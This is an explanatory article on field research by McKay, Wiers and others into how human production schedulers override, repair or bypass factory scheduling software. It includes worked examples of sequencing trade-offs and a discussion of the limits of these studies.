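# Field studies of factory schedulers working around scheduling software

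## What schedulers and scheduling software do

Production scheduling means deciding which job runs on which machine, and when. Many factories use software for some of this work, and almost all of them also rely on a person, the scheduler, to decide what to do with the software's plan. Since the late 1980s, a few researchers have watched schedulers at work in factories, notably Kenneth McKay of the University of Waterloo in Canada and Vincent Wiers of Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. They found that schedulers changed parts of the software's plans, rejected individual recommendations, or ignored the plans altogether, often because of facts that were not in the software.

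It is harder to establish whether the changes helped and how much of a scheduler's knowledge a program could hold. Both questions are relevant to who decides what a factory makes, since the machines may run on a different plan from the one on the screen.

### Planning, scheduling and dispatching

Planning sets quantities, dates and capacity over weeks or months. In March, for example, a pump factory's planner might decide to build 400 pumps in May and run a second shift to do it. The scheduler then assigns the lathe to cut shafts for one order on Tuesday morning and for another that afternoon. Dispatching is choosing which order to run next when, say, four are waiting at the lathe on Tuesday. Operators and supervisors on the shop floor, the production area, often make that choice.

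Textbooks arrange these activities in a hierarchy. In *Organizational, systems and human issues in production planning, scheduling and control*, MacCarthy (2006) describes how decisions at the higher levels limit those below, down to the release of work orders to the shop floor. But Wiers and McKay (2006) report in *The human factor in planning and scheduling* that there are no clean boundaries between planning, scheduling and dispatching in real factories, and that one person often does some of each, depending on the situation. Job titles are also unreliable, since someone with the title "planner" may spend the day telling machine operators what to run. The workable definition of a scheduler is therefore whoever decides which job runs on which machine and when.

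Sequencing, the part of scheduling that most algorithms address, means putting a given set of jobs in order on given machines. The difference between sequencing and scheduling as a whole causes misunderstandings. Van der Krogt, Little and Simonis, who built scheduling systems for industry, write in *Scheduling in the Real World* (2009) that researchers use "scheduling problem" to mean a question of sequence, while schedulers use it to mean the troubles of the day. MacCarthy adds that producing the schedule may be a small part of a scheduler's work compared with making sure it is carried out.

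### What the software takes in and puts out

Factories usually run several pieces of planning software in a chain. *Marrying math and mind* (Azani, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard chain. A demand forecast feeds a master production schedule, which lists what products to make, when and at which site. Material requirements planning (MRP) turns that schedule into a list of materials, and job-shop scheduling then puts the work in sequence.

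MRP works back from demand for finished products to dates and quantities for making or buying parts. Suppose 100 pumps must be ready at the end of week 10, each pump needs one casting, and 30 castings are in stock. The database lists lead times of one week for assembly and three weeks for delivery from the foundry. MRP then issues two instructions: order 70 castings by the end of week 6, and start assembly at the end of week 9. The one-week lead time for assembly is fixed, whether the assembly area is idle or has a month of work waiting. MacCarthy counts fixed lead times among the basic technical problems of MRP, and also notes that MRP does not deal with sequencing on the shop floor.

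Advanced planning and scheduling (APS) systems fill that gap by computing plans or schedules subject to limits on machines, people and materials. A typical system takes in the orders and their due dates, each product's route through the machines, the processing and set-up times, the hours each machine is available, and the stock. It produces a start and finish time for every operation, often as a Gantt chart, in which each machine has a row and each job is a bar along a time axis.

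Tinham's trade-press article *Could 80% of us be best served by finite scheduling?* gives a good example of what scheduling software can do. Birkbys Plastics, which made car mouldings with about 70 moulding machines and 580 tools, was adding an APS system to its existing software. If one job was due in seven days and a similar job using the same tool would run in five, the system let the user bring the later job forward. This would save a set-up, though the factory would carry a little more stock for a while. A person could easily spot one such opportunity, but would need a computer to find them all among some 780 finished products.

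*A Review and Classification of Computer-Based Manufacturing Scheduling Tools* (Dios and Framinan, 2016) includes both programs that only check whether a person's schedule is feasible and programs that propose an optimal one. Many of the tools let the user change a schedule after a breakdown or a rush order by shifting the affected jobs, splitting a job to fit the gaps, or looking for another machine. Some let the user drag the bars on the Gantt chart. The designers of these tools therefore expected people to alter the output, so an altered schedule does not by itself mean that anything has gone wrong.

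Most advanced planning and scheduling (APS) systems solve what *A conceptual framework of the applicability of production scheduling* (Romero-Silva, Santos and Hurtado-Hernández, 2022) calls a static and deterministic problem. In such a problem, all the jobs are available at the start, their times are known exactly, and nothing changes while the schedule runs.

The data are a separate difficulty. *Guidelines for the deployment and implementation of manufacturing scheduling systems* (Framinan and Ruiz, 2012) cites one case in which the necessary data were in more than 20 places, and another in which less than half of the data were consistent. In a factory where van der Krogt and colleagues worked, people often forgot to scan the equipment they were working on. The records then showed a free workstation and a product waiting in a queue when someone was already working on the product. A human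 scheduler can recognise the mistake and allow for it, but a scheduling program treats the record as correct and will send another job to the same station.

### Feasible in the model, impossible on the shop floor

A feasible schedule is one that can go ahead as written. Wiers and McKay describe four tests that mathematical work on sequencing usually applies:

1. No machine has work that it cannot do. A drill that takes one item at a time gets drilling only, one item at a time.
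2. Machines have work only during the hours when they are available.
3. The steps of a job come in the required order.
4. No job starts before it is there to be worked on.

Among the sequences that pass, the software looks for one with a low (or high) value on some measure, such as total hours of lateness.

A sequence that passes the four tests is feasible in the model, but it will work in the factory only if much else is true. Wiers and McKay list ten assumptions, mostly unstated, that they found in mathematical formulations. Three of them concern what goes into the problem: that a fairly small set of facts captures its main features, that the objective stays the same over the whole period, and that work can be late. The last assumption may fail for a part whose absence would stop a customer's assembly line. A formula can trade an hour's delay on that part against an hour's delay on something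 else, but the factory may not be able to.

Three more assumptions are about time. The constraints that determine whether a schedule is feasible do not change during the period. Every hour is alike, and Mondays, shifts, holidays and seasons make no difference. A machine's capability and output stay much the same once people have learned to run it.

The other four rule out interactions that occur on a real shop floor. Under them, the processing a job needs does not depend on the circumstances, jobs do not cause trouble for machines, the state of a machine does not affect the work on it, and operations, routes and quantities do not change in response to how production is going.

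When one of these assumptions fails, somebody has to add logic to the software or step in by hand. Wiers and McKay accept that the shop floor can simply follow the software's plan in some process industries, in highly automated work cells and on mechanically controlled assembly lines. They suggest checking whether a late change adds cost or effort. If the planned order is a, b, c and the operator can start with c without adding either as the rest of the plan unfolds, the change does not matter. Problems arise where plans change every half hour and each change wastes something.

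Portougal and Robb (2000), in *Production Scheduling Theory*, go further and argue that sequencing theory is relevant in few settings. Where making a product takes less time than the planning period, they say, the order of the jobs seldom matters, and where it takes longer, managers often negotiate for enough capacity to make scheduling fairly easy. Their evidence is consulting experience in Australasia, so it is hard to know how widely the claim applies. It is still a useful warning against generalizing from the field studies to all manufacturing, because the studies come largely from factories where job order matters and conditions are unstable.

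It would also be unfair to treat the ten assumptions as blunders. Conway, Maxwell and Miller, whose 1967 book *Theory of Scheduling* shaped the field, said openly that their idealised problem represented no individual real situation exactly. Van der Krogt and colleagues quote them as saying that the results are information to use alongside judgement about everything else. Framinan and Ruiz mention a system that failed partly because its builders tried to include every constraint that the human scheduler observed. Any usable model leaves things out, so what matters for a given factory is which things are left out and whether somebody there knows those things.

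### One machine, three jobs

A single missing fact can turn a good schedule into a poor one. In an invented example, one machine has three jobs to do, starting at hour 0. Job A takes 4 hours and is due at hour 4, job B takes 2 hours and is due at hour 7, and job C takes 3 hours and is due at hour 9. Lateness is the number of hours by which a job misses its due time, and an early job counts as zero.

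In the order A-B-C, the jobs finish at hours 4, 6 and 9, and none is late. No other order does as well, and any competent program will find this one.

The scheduler, however, has heard that a fitter repaired the machine overnight, and knows that the machine may spoil its first job after such a repair. A spoiled job must be rerun at once, and the second run comes out right. If the machine spoils A, then A, B and C finish at hours 8, 10 and 13, which makes A 4 hours late, B 3 and C 4, a total of 11. If B goes first and isn't spoiled, B finishes at hour 2, A at hour 6 and C at hour 9, so only A is late, by 2 hours. If the machine spoils B, then B, A and C finish at hours 4, 8 and 11, which makes A 4 hours late and C 2, a total of 6.

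| Order | Total lateness if the first job is good | Total lateness if it is spoiled | Expected lateness at a 50% chance of spoilage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 0 | 11 | 5.5 |
| A-C-B | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| B-A-C | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B-C-A | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| C-A-B | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| C-B-A | 5 | 9 | 7 |

For a chance of spoilage *p*, the expected lateness is 11*p* for A-B-C and 2 + 4*p* for B-A-C. The two are equal when 7*p* = 2, so B-A-C is better once the chance exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. Above that point it also beats the other four orders, because B is short and has time to spare, so losing it adds the least lateness.

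Some schedulers choose a certain type of job to go next on a machine that has just come back from repair. Framinan and Ruiz mention this among the rules of thumb that researchers have recorded.

The software falls short in this example because it assumes that the state of the machine does not affect the work. Given a figure for *p*, a program would do the arithmetic faster than any scheduler, and A-B-C passes all four tests of feasibility. But the database had no field for the news that made the assumption wrong. McKay calls such information, which schedulers use but manufacturing information systems do not normally hold, enriched data.

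A scheduler who is too nervous about repairs can also make matters worse. If the true chance of spoilage is 10%, A-B-C has an expected lateness of 1.1 hours and B-A-C one of 2.4. A single morning's results can't show who was right. Even if the chance is 50%, the machine works properly about half the time, and on those days job A is recorded as two hours late when the computer's plan would have had it on time. Anyone who judged the scheduler from those records without knowing about the repair would think the scheduler had made a mistake.

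### Repair, override and bypass

A scheduler who swaps A and B and leaves C where it was has repaired the schedule, changing one part and keeping the rest. The scheduler has also overridden the recommendation that A should go first. "Repair" describes a change to a schedule and "override" describes a decision, so an override need not involve a schedule. A planner who orders 100 castings when the MRP recommendation is 70 has overridden MRP without moving any jobs.

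Bypass is more drastic, because the scheduler works outside the software and the software's plan no longer guides the work. At one factory that Wiers and McKay mention, the schedulers began each day by deleting the software's plan and building a new one by hand. They describe this as 100% rejection, whereas acceptance might be 100% in an automated cell that runs without human intervention. For cases in between, they suggest a rough measure of how good a computer's starting plan is: how much of it the scheduler keeps.

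This is an imperfect measure of quality, because schedulers can reject a good plan out of stubbornness or accept a bad one when they are tired. Wiers and McKay describe the deleted plan in one sentence, without giving the schedulers' reasons or comparing results. Their account shows that schedulers can bypass the software completely, but not whether doing so was wise in this case. It also shows that counting software use can be misleading, because the program at that factory ran every day even though its plan was deleted.

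A scheduler's reasons for rejecting a plan matter because different reasons call for different remedies. Wiers and McKay separate plans that cannot happen from plans that could happen but would be a poor use of the firm's resources. A plan that sends work to a machine with no operator cannot happen, and better data might fix it. In the three-job example, A-B-C could go ahead, but the scheduler rejects it as not worth the risk.

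Human schedulers also break constraints they ought to keep. Van der Krogt and colleagues describe a system for scheduling lorries that carry poultry from farms to food processors. The human schedulers had often overloaded the lorries to make the schedule more efficient, which exposed the firm to heavy fines on animal welfare and road safety grounds. The software kept to the limits, so the human schedules may well have looked better on paper.

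Software vendors have their own argument against departing from the plan. Ron Bligh, a specialist at the software company Mapics, told Tinham that when operators at one work centre depart from the schedule, the next work centre's schedule immediately becomes worthless. This is true in a tightly linked factory, where a sensible change at one machine can cause problems three machines later. The argument also supports entering the change in the software, which a scheduler who has bypassed it has no reason to do.

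### Why researchers went into factories

For a long time, researchers usually studied human scheduling by giving a person and an algorithm the same jobs, data and measure of success, then comparing the results. In 1989 Sanderson reviewed 25 years of laboratory and field research on people in scheduling. According to Wiers and McKay's summary of the review, the laboratory studies mostly compared unaided people with scheduling techniques, tried out combinations of the two, or tested different displays. The tasks varied so much, and researchers repeated so few of the experiments, that general conclusions were hard to draw. Sanderson thought it was no longer useful to ask whether people or algorithms were better, because their strengths seemed complementary. Researchers would need to understand what human schedulers did before the two could be combined.

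Even a carefully designed contest of that kind cannot show how often news like the overnight repair arrives in a real factory, who brings it to the scheduler, or what the scheduler does when the database has no place for it. If the experimenter leaves the repair out of a laboratory version of the three-job example, A-B-C is the right answer and the algorithm cannot do worse than the person. If the experimenter supplies the repair and its odds as data, the algorithm can use them as well as the person can.

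In a field study, the researcher sits in the scheduling office, notes each decision and the information behind it, and compares the official plan with what the machines then do. In ethnography, a method from anthropology, the researcher stays long enough to learn people's vocabulary and routines and to notice practices that nobody would think to mention in an interview. Romero-Silva and colleagues argue that research on scheduling as a continuing task, which includes monitoring and control as well as making schedules, has to rest on observation of real scheduling.

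MacCarthy recounts several early attempts at fieldwork, from the 1960s and early 1970s, that tried to turn what a scheduler or planner did into formulas. Dutton simulated the behaviour of a scheduler at a box manufacturer. Hurst and McNamara reduced the decision rules of a planner in a textile mill to an equation for assigning orders to machines. They left out whatever they considered subjective, which probably included a fair part of what McKay and Wiers later looked for.

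Researchers have less control in a factory than in a laboratory, because they can't run the same day twice, once with the scheduler's plan and once with the computer's. The studies also cover few factories, and most relied on short visits. Wiers and McKay give one or two weeks per factory as an example. In two weeks a researcher can see a scheduler deal with a breakdown, but not the effect of the time of year.

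Surveys reach many more firms than field studies, and the older ones give some idea of scheduling practice when this research began. In 1994 Halsall, Muhlemann and Price looked at smaller British firms in *A review of production planning and scheduling in smaller manufacturing companies*. A few years later Wiers and van der Schaaf, in *A framework decision support in production scheduling tasks*, still described scheduling in industry as mainly manual work, despite immense research efforts.

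LaForge and Craighead (2000), in *Computer-Based Scheduling in Manufacturing Firms*, surveyed manufacturers across the United States. Many were disappointed with their scheduling systems, although some reported significant benefits. In Tinham's account of the results, 25% of the firms had software that scheduled within the limits of their capacity, and only 6% of those used it for the entire facility. Firms that used it throughout, connected it to their other systems and produced a new schedule at least daily had the best results, including roughly 20% better on-time delivery. Tinham concedes that the software was unlikely to be those firms' only initiative. They may well be better run in other ways too.

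A British market survey from about the same time put the share of sites with such software at 22%, but its research manager warned that it did not cover whether anyone was using the software. These figures are a quarter of a century old and are little evidence of present use. A survey of ownership today would still count a factory whose schedulers delete the computer's plan every morning.

Research on the people involved is still scarce. Azani and colleagues searched for work in English published since 2000 and found 59,404 articles on production planning. Of these, 34,397 concerned the design of planning systems, and 856 (about 1.4%) discussed the role of people. They cut the 856 to 55 by title, then to 15 by reading the abstracts and full texts. They added 9 by following citations, for a final sample of 24.

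The exact numbers depend on the search terms, which included words such as "cognitive" and "bias" that a plain factory study might never use. Nine of the 24 present conceptual models. Seven deal specifically with job-shop scheduling, and Azani and colleagues class only two of those as empirical studies. The other five are laboratory experiments or conceptual work. Because the search starts in 2000, it also misses some of the longest observation of schedulers done by then, the two six-month field studies that McKay reported in 1992.

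## McKay's study of a printed circuit board factory

### From short visits to six-month studies

McKay's first fieldwork was a series of short case studies of scheduling in job shops, which are factories where different jobs take different routes through the same machines. He drew on them for his 1987 master's dissertation at Waterloo. In *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory*, McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott (1988) asked which parts of scheduling theory were relevant to job shops. They used a preliminary field study to argue that the methods of operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocating resources) and artificial intelligence often did not fit a situation that kept changing. They considered those methods suitable only for factories that are fundamentally static and behave like the models.

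According to McKay and Black's *Aversion Dynamics* (2006), the short case studies had already suggested that schedulers spent a large part of their time anticipating problems and making up special sequences of work to deal with them. McKay, Buzacott and Safayeni took up the point in a 1989 paper on the scheduler's knowledge of uncertainty. Summarising the early fieldwork, Wiers and McKay write that people coped better than the software of the time with goals and constraints that were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and that seldom held for more than a few hours. People could negotiate with operators, customers and suppliers. They also filled gaps in the data with things they had learned earlier, often before they knew how the knowledge would be useful.

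Experienced factory workers would not have been surprised by any of this. In about 1918 F. G. Coburn wrote that a "schedule man" needed enough imagination to "foresee trouble" in his charts, and enough persistence to keep pressing department heads until they acted. But Coburn was describing what a good scheduler should do, while McKay wanted to record in detail what schedulers actually did.

For his doctoral thesis, finished in 1992, McKay did two six-month field studies, one of them at a printed circuit board factory. He used task analysis, which breaks a job down into its decisions and the information each one needs. Wiers and McKay say he recorded what the schedulers controlled, when they controlled it, and what feedback they relied on. He paid most attention to decisions that were not routine, and looked at how the scheduler had detected a threat and responded to it.

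McKay and Black call a decision mechanical if it applies a rule blindly to ordinary manufacturing data, such as due dates and processing times. A computer could make such a decision. A non-mechanical decision also uses enriched data and needs some human judgement.

If a decision counts as non-mechanical because it used information from outside the system, then it is true by definition that non-mechanical decisions used such information. The empirical findings are how many of these decisions there were, what the information was, and what the scheduler did with it. Adding a field to a factory's database can also change which decisions count as non-mechanical.

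### The factory and its official procedure

A printed circuit board carries and connects the components of an electronic device. Placement machines put the components on the bare board, and switching products usually means loading different components. McKay and Black write that the industry's machines, processes and line layouts change frequently because technology, demand, materials and staff change. A measured processing time may therefore be out of date within months.

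*'Common sense' realities of planning and scheduling in printed circuit board production* (McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott, 1995), the main published account of the factory, compares the formal scheduling procedure with the informal one. McKay and colleagues use "instability" to mean the state of a factory going through a change, expected or not, such as a machine failure or a new policy or procedure. They include expected changes because a scheduler can know the date of a machine upgrade without knowing how the machine will behave the morning after.

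McKay's thesis examined, in part, how well hierarchical production planning, in which each level of management sets limits for the level below, dealt with uncertainty. In this kind of planning, the scheduler is expected to treat capacity, demand and the machines as fixed and fit the work to them. Wiers and McKay report that the scheduler at the circuit board factory tried to change all three: how much capacity there was and where it went, how much customers wanted, and the technical characteristics of the machines, for instance to reduce set-ups.

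In an invented example, a placement machine has 8 hours available today. One batch of boards needs 5 hours, another needs 4, and the changeover between them takes 1 hour, so the work needs 10 hours whichever batch goes first. A sequencing program can compare the two sequences and report which is less late, but it cannot find a schedule that finishes today because none exists. A scheduler can ring the customer for the second batch and ask to deliver half of it tomorrow. If the customer agrees, today's work falls to 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 hours and fits. Two hours of overtime would also work. The scheduler could also shorten the changeover by leaving shared components on the machine, but would still need to find at least another hour elsewhere.

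The program takes the 8 hours and the size of the order as fixed inputs, but the scheduler treated both as negotiable. Negotiating them has consequences that the program's schedule does not show, such as an overtime bill or a customer who has done the factory a favour and will expect one in return.

The scheduler had to know whom to ask and what was going on in order to negotiate, and MacCarthy identifies the scheduler's information network as one of the important findings of the circuit board study. Wiers and McKay list the information that planners, schedulers and dispatchers used, and much of it is not what one would expect to find in a production database. The list includes office politics, gossip, and the motivation and absences of operators, foremen, salesmen and suppliers. It also includes the capacity, age, state of maintenance and sensitivity of machines, and the stability and risk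 of materials.

The scheduler checked this information, added to it, condensed it, and used some items only as a cue to find out more. One decision in McKay's fieldwork depended on a crew's attitude during training. That attitude determined one job's place in the schedule, on one shift on one day, and affected no other decision in the period being planned.

### Four schedules at once

The circuit board scheduler also kept more than one schedule. Wiers and McKay describe four:

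- a political schedule, for everyone to see
- a realistic schedule
- an idealistic schedule
- an optimistic schedule, which the scheduler passed on to the line by word of mouth

Suppose the factory has promised a customer 400 boards by Friday. The political schedule shows Friday. The realistic schedule shows the following Monday, because the scheduler distrusts one of the placement machines and privately expects to finish then. The idealistic schedule shows Wednesday, when the boards would be ready if every machine ran perfectly and every component arrived. The people on the line hear that the boards should be done on Thursday.

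The labels of the political and optimistic schedules indicate their audiences, which suggest their uses. The political schedule was public, so it probably had to be acceptable to the managers and departments that read it. The optimistic schedule may have set a demanding but believable target to get the line moving, with some room if the work slipped. The names of the other two suggest that the scheduler would use the realistic schedule to decide whom to warn and what to prepare, and might use the idealistic one to show how much the factory was losing to its troubles.

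MacCarthy treats the multiple schedules as a political necessity, and notes separately that the factory's performance measures affected how the scheduler behaved. The two findings may well be connected, because a scheduler whose superiors check the published dates has a reason to publish dates they will like and work from another list. The drawback is that a manager who reads only the published schedule may be the last to learn that a job is unlikely to be finished on its published date.

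Wiers and McKay report seeing multiple schedules in every factory they have been involved in. This is based on their own experience, not a survey, but even if the practice is common rather than universal, it creates a problem for anyone who studies scheduling from documents. If the scheduler publishes the software's plan unchanged as the political schedule, comparing the two will suggest that the scheduler accepted the plan completely, even though the machines run on a different schedule. The optimistic schedule is even harder to study, because instructions passed on orally leave no document, and a researcher has to be present to hear them.

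### Rules for expecting trouble

The circuit board scheduler used more than one hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, to anticipate problems and take precautions. McKay and Black explain how such rules worked using the example of a scheduler they call Ralph, whom McKay studied for six months. They do not say whether Ralph worked at the circuit board factory, so his habits may not be among the hundred heuristics.

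In the main example, a factory normally works back from the due date and starts each job as late as it can. An order is due on the last day of the month and takes two days to make, but the factory has not made the part for six months. Ordinary scheduling software would schedule the job to start two days before the end of the month. Ralph would start earlier, because many things could have changed since the last run. He might start the whole job early enough to get new material and begin again if it failed, or he might run a small test batch early and make the rest at the end of the month once he knew everything worked.

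To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the month has 20 working days and replacement material takes 5 days to arrive.

| Plan | If the first run is good | If the first run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Start on day 19 | Finished on day 20, on time | Material arrives by day 25, finished on day 27, 7 days late |
| Start the whole job on day 12 | Finished on day 13, then 7 days in stock | Material arrives by day 18, finished on day 20, on time |
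| Test a few boards on day 12, make the rest from day 19 | Finished on day 20, after an extra set-up | Only a few boards spoiled, with time to fix the problem before day 19 |

The early start requires 2 + 5 + 2 = 9 days, so it begins on day 12. It ties up money in finished boards and takes two days of machine time that another job may need, while the test batch requires an extra set-up. If parts that have been out of production for six months nearly always run well, the software's plan is the best of the three.

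Other heuristics dealt with anticipated disruptions. If a machine stops during a long job, the factory may have to scrap the job or set it up twice. Schedulers who expected a stoppage sometimes left the machine idle or gave it a less important job. Leaving a machine idle while work is waiting looks like a mistake, and most scheduling programs would assign the work to it.

Schedulers could also act when they did not know the date of a change. McKay and Black describe a change due some time next month. The scheduler looks for upcoming jobs that the change might disrupt and moves them earlier, but not so early that they pile up in stock. If the change then comes at a bad moment, those jobs still have time to wait until things settle down.

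The scheduler used these rules only when there was some sign of trouble. Each rule changed the usual priorities, and the change either faded as the danger passed or ended at a definite point. In the meantime, the scheduler weighed special decisions against each other and rarely described any of them on its own. McKay and several colleagues later turned some of the heuristics into algorithms, which showed that such rules could be described formally, but knowing when to apply them was harder.

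The exact number of heuristics matters little, because it depends on how finely the researcher divides them. "Start early if the part has not run for months" and "start early if the operator is new" could be two rules, or one rule with two triggers. A different observer might have counted forty. By any count, the scheduler was doing much more than sorting jobs by due date.

### Counting the unusual decisions

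In a later account of the thesis, Wiers and McKay say that McKay recorded and coded about 250 non-routine decisions at one of the factories during the study. The total excludes the straightforward matching of material, job, machine and time, so it doesn't show by itself how common non-routine decisions were.

The other figure is a share. About 10% of all the scheduling decisions made by one scheduler were exceptions, in Wiers and McKay's account, and McKay and Black attach the same percentage to Ralph. Neither account says that the 250 decisions were Ralph's, or puts the name of the circuit board factory to either number. If both figures did describe the same person and the same category, he would have made some 2,500 decisions in six months, or about 20 each working day. That is believable, but it is arithmetic on an assumption and should not be quoted as a finding. (The roughly 30% of extra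 information that McKay judged hard to computerise is different again, since it refers to data and not to decisions.)

The two accounts also describe the 10% differently. McKay and Black describe these as decisions about future risks and how to counter them. Wiers and McKay say that most of the events behind the exceptions were ones the scheduler thought routine, such as a machine failure or a batch of the wrong parts. These are problems that have already happened, though the two descriptions can be reconciled because a machine failure is also a warning about the first job to run after the repair. The percentage doesn't show how much of the work was anticipating problems and how much was dealing with existing ones.

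Wiers and McKay add that although the triggers were familiar, the final sequence of work was different in almost every case. They take this as support for seeing the scheduler as a problem solver. This support is weaker than it seems, because even a very simple rule, such as running the least urgent job first after a repair, would give a different sequence nearly every time, since different jobs would be waiting. To show that the scheduler was inventing solutions, the study would need evidence that the reasoning varied as well as the result.

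The exceptional 10% of Ralph's decisions affected the schedule out of proportion to their number. According to McKay and Black, Ralph settled them first and had to fit the other work around them. Wiers and McKay say that most of the scheduler's time and effort went into assessing and reducing risks. A program might have made many of the ordinary decisions, but even one that made 90% of all decisions correctly could still save the scheduler little time. If it got the exceptions wrong, many of its routine decisions would be wrong too.

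### The morning routine

McKay and Buzacott (2000), in *The application of computerized production control systems in job shop environments*, described how these decisions fitted into a day. They drew on two field studies of factories that had considered computer aids for scheduling, and divided the scheduler's task into seven steps, which Wiers and McKay describe as follows.

1. The scheduler assesses the situation. What has changed in the shipping requirements, what did the factory build in the last 24 hours, and what is in stock? The result is an up-to-date picture of supply and demand.
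2. The scheduler picks out the crises, usually the most important jobs or those with the least room for manoeuvre. These become the anchors.
3. The scheduler deals with the crises, by changing the order of jobs or moving them to other machines, and if necessary by changing quantities, materials, dates, processes or crews.
4. The scheduler updates the rest of the schedule around the anchors and compares it with existing plans. Making room for the urgent jobs may have made other jobs impossible.
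5. The scheduler looks further ahead for problems, including ones that the morning's own changes have caused.
6. The scheduler tries to solve those problems by moving work around. Where that fails, some constraint has to give.
7. The scheduler places the remaining work by rote.

Sequencing rules belong mainly in the last step, after the scheduler has dealt with everything difficult. This is almost the reverse of having software produce a complete schedule that a person then corrects. Neither order is wrong in itself. In a calm factory, steps 2 to 6 involve little work, and the scheduler could go almost directly from the assessment to the rote work, which a program can do.

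McKay and Buzacott conclude that algorithms have limited benefits in a typical job shop, but that computers can help with information overload, filtering cues, and problem solving. A program could help in steps 1 and 2 by comparing last night's stock with this morning's orders, far faster than a person can, and picking out the twenty lines that have changed from the two thousand that have not. It can try out a new job sequence in step 3 and work out the consequences in step 4. Wiers and McKay agree that software can assist with resequencing, but they leave the negotiation of new dates, crews or quantities to people. Projecting stock forward would reveal some of the problems in step 5, though not the ones that depend on gossip about a supplier.

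At one of the factories the model was based on, the scheduler might have to finish the first two steps before the day-shift supervisors arrived at 6:30 in the morning. The supervisors were available until 6:50, so that was the time to settle the crises and update the schedule. There was a production status meeting at 6:50, and the workers came in at 7:00. The last three steps had to be complete by the full production meeting at 8:00.

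Twenty minutes for steps 3 and 4 would be hard for any software to meet. A program that needed half an hour to compute a schedule would finish too late for the meeting, and so would a fast one if the scheduler first had to type in everything the supervisors had just said. The assessment, by contrast, could be done by a slower program running overnight and be ready before anyone arrived, provided that the night shift's records were correct.

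The routine also varied with the calendar. A factory might get a new short-term forecast every Friday and a new long-term one in the last week of the month, and a large enough surprise could force the scheduler to reconsider the whole plan at any time of day. This is one case where the mathematical assumption that every hour is alike is false.

McKay and Buzacott had trouble finding out how schedulers used commercial tools within a day like this. Vendors would not share the information, and few customers who had spent heavily on a tool carried out an unbiased review or made the results public. A firm might own a program and use it only to sketch the next few days, while the people on the shop floor chose the next job without it. In 2000 McKay and Buzacott wrote that some vendors still avoided job shops whenever possible, and that installations there were slow and needed heavy customisation.

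### How far one scheduler's case goes

The scheduler in the circuit board study did work that did not consist of putting jobs in order from data in the system. Close observation of this one person is enough to refute the general claim that schedulers' work consists of that. Six months is also long enough for a researcher to see several month-ends and to see whether a precaution taken in one week works in a later one.

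The findings may not extend to other factories. Wiers and McKay distinguish four types of factory and place McKay's fieldwork in the most uncertain type, where neither the information nor the execution of the plan is reliable. A scheduler in such a factory will spend more time on problems than one who schedules a bottling line, so there is no reason to expect 10% of decisions to be exceptions in other factories, or in this one if it becomes more stable.

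Not all schedulers were like Ralph. McKay and Black describe others who did not look ahead, treated every problem as random, and reacted to each one as it came. Some were new and did not know better. Management had ordered some to follow fixed rules and ignore what they knew. Others had once tried to make good schedules but gave up because nobody followed them.

McKay's thesis reported that where a situation called for non-mechanical decisions and nobody made them, the factory was costly, ineffective and chaotic. A lack of foresight may have caused the chaos, but the schedulers who had given up suggest that the chaos may have come first. If other people keep changing the plan, the factory will be in disorder and its scheduler will stop trying to anticipate problems. An observer could then wrongly conclude that the lack of foresight had caused the disorder. Both effects could be at work in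 the same plant.

Individual precautions are hard to judge from production records, as in the three-job example. Even if Ralph saved a delivery by starting a job early, the records would show only a failed run and an ordinary delivery. A fair assessment would need a list, made in advance, of the problems he expected, and a count of how many occurred. McKay and Black acknowledge that good schedulers sometimes prepare for problems that do not occur, and that not everything a scheduler does is right.

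A study of one scheduler also cannot show which habits come from the job and which from the person. Ralph's caution about old parts may have been a sensible response to his factory that any competent successor would have learned within a year, or it may have been particular to him. To find out, a researcher would need to study several schedulers doing much the same work under much the same conditions.

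## Wiers's studies of a truck factory and other plants

### Four schedulers at a truck company

Wiers made a comparison of roughly this kind at a truck manufacturer. His 1996 paper, *A Quantitative Field Study of the Decision Behavior of four Shop Floor Schedulers*, includes schedulers in charge of equal production units, each a part of the factory with its own schedule. Wiers tried to measure what schedulers did and what resulted, whereas McKay had recorded individual decisions and looked for the reasons behind them.

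Wiers and McKay describe the model as having three groups of variables: performance, actions and disturbances. In a unit that machines axles, plausible examples would be the percentage of orders finished on time, the hours of overtime the scheduler arranged, and the hours lost to breakdowns.

A model of this kind needs to include the disturbances because schedulers tend to act when things are going badly. In a hypothetical example, a unit has the same number of orders every week for 20 weeks, and its scheduler arranges overtime in ten of them.

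| | With overtime | Without overtime |
|---|---|---|
| Calm weeks | 2 weeks, 96% on time | 8 weeks, 92% on time |
| Weeks with breakdowns | 8 weeks, 76% on time | 2 weeks, 70% on time |
| All weeks | 80% on time | 87.6% on time |

On-time delivery is 4 percentage points better with overtime in calm weeks and 6 points better in bad ones. Over all 20 weeks, though, it is worse with overtime, because the scheduler mostly arranged overtime after machines had failed. An analyst who ignored the breakdowns would wrongly conclude that overtime makes orders late.

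The schedulers of equal units behaved quite differently. This suggests that the work alone does not determine how a scheduler behaves, which a study of one person could not show. But units that are equal on paper can still differ in ways that matter to a scheduler, such as an older machine or a less willing crew. Laboratory simulations avoid this problem by giving everyone the same factory. Wiers and McKay cite a 1995 study by Moray in which people supervised a simulated production system. Some scheduled parts of it by hand even when nothing was wrong, possibly to prevent faults, while others left the scheduling to the system.

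Wiers also found that a "good" schedule did not guarantee good performance. The three-job example shows one way this can happen, since the order with no lateness on paper had the second-worst result if the machine spoiled the first job. The finding complicates research on scheduling algorithms, which usually compares them by the quality of the schedules they produce. It doesn't show that the schedule makes no difference, because a better schedule could improve the odds of good performance every week and still be followed by poor performance in some weeks because of a breakdown.

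### Actions that help now and hurt later

Some of the schedulers' actions helped in the short term but did harm in the longer term. In an invented example, a moulding machine works 40 hours a week and is making an order of red parts that needs 30 hours. A blue order needs 42 hours and is due at the end of the second week, at hour 80. Changing colour takes 4 hours. Another red order needs 10 hours and is not due until the third week.

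If the scheduler follows the due dates, the machine finishes the first red order at hour 30, changes colour, and finishes the blue order at hour 76. If the scheduler runs the two red orders together, the machine produces parts for all 40 hours of the first week instead of 36, but the blue order finishes at hour 86, six hours late. Running the red orders together may still have been the right choice, because it also avoids a change back to red in the third week. But anyone who looked at the first two weeks separately would see a clear gain in one and a late order in the other, and might blame the delay on the size of the blue order.

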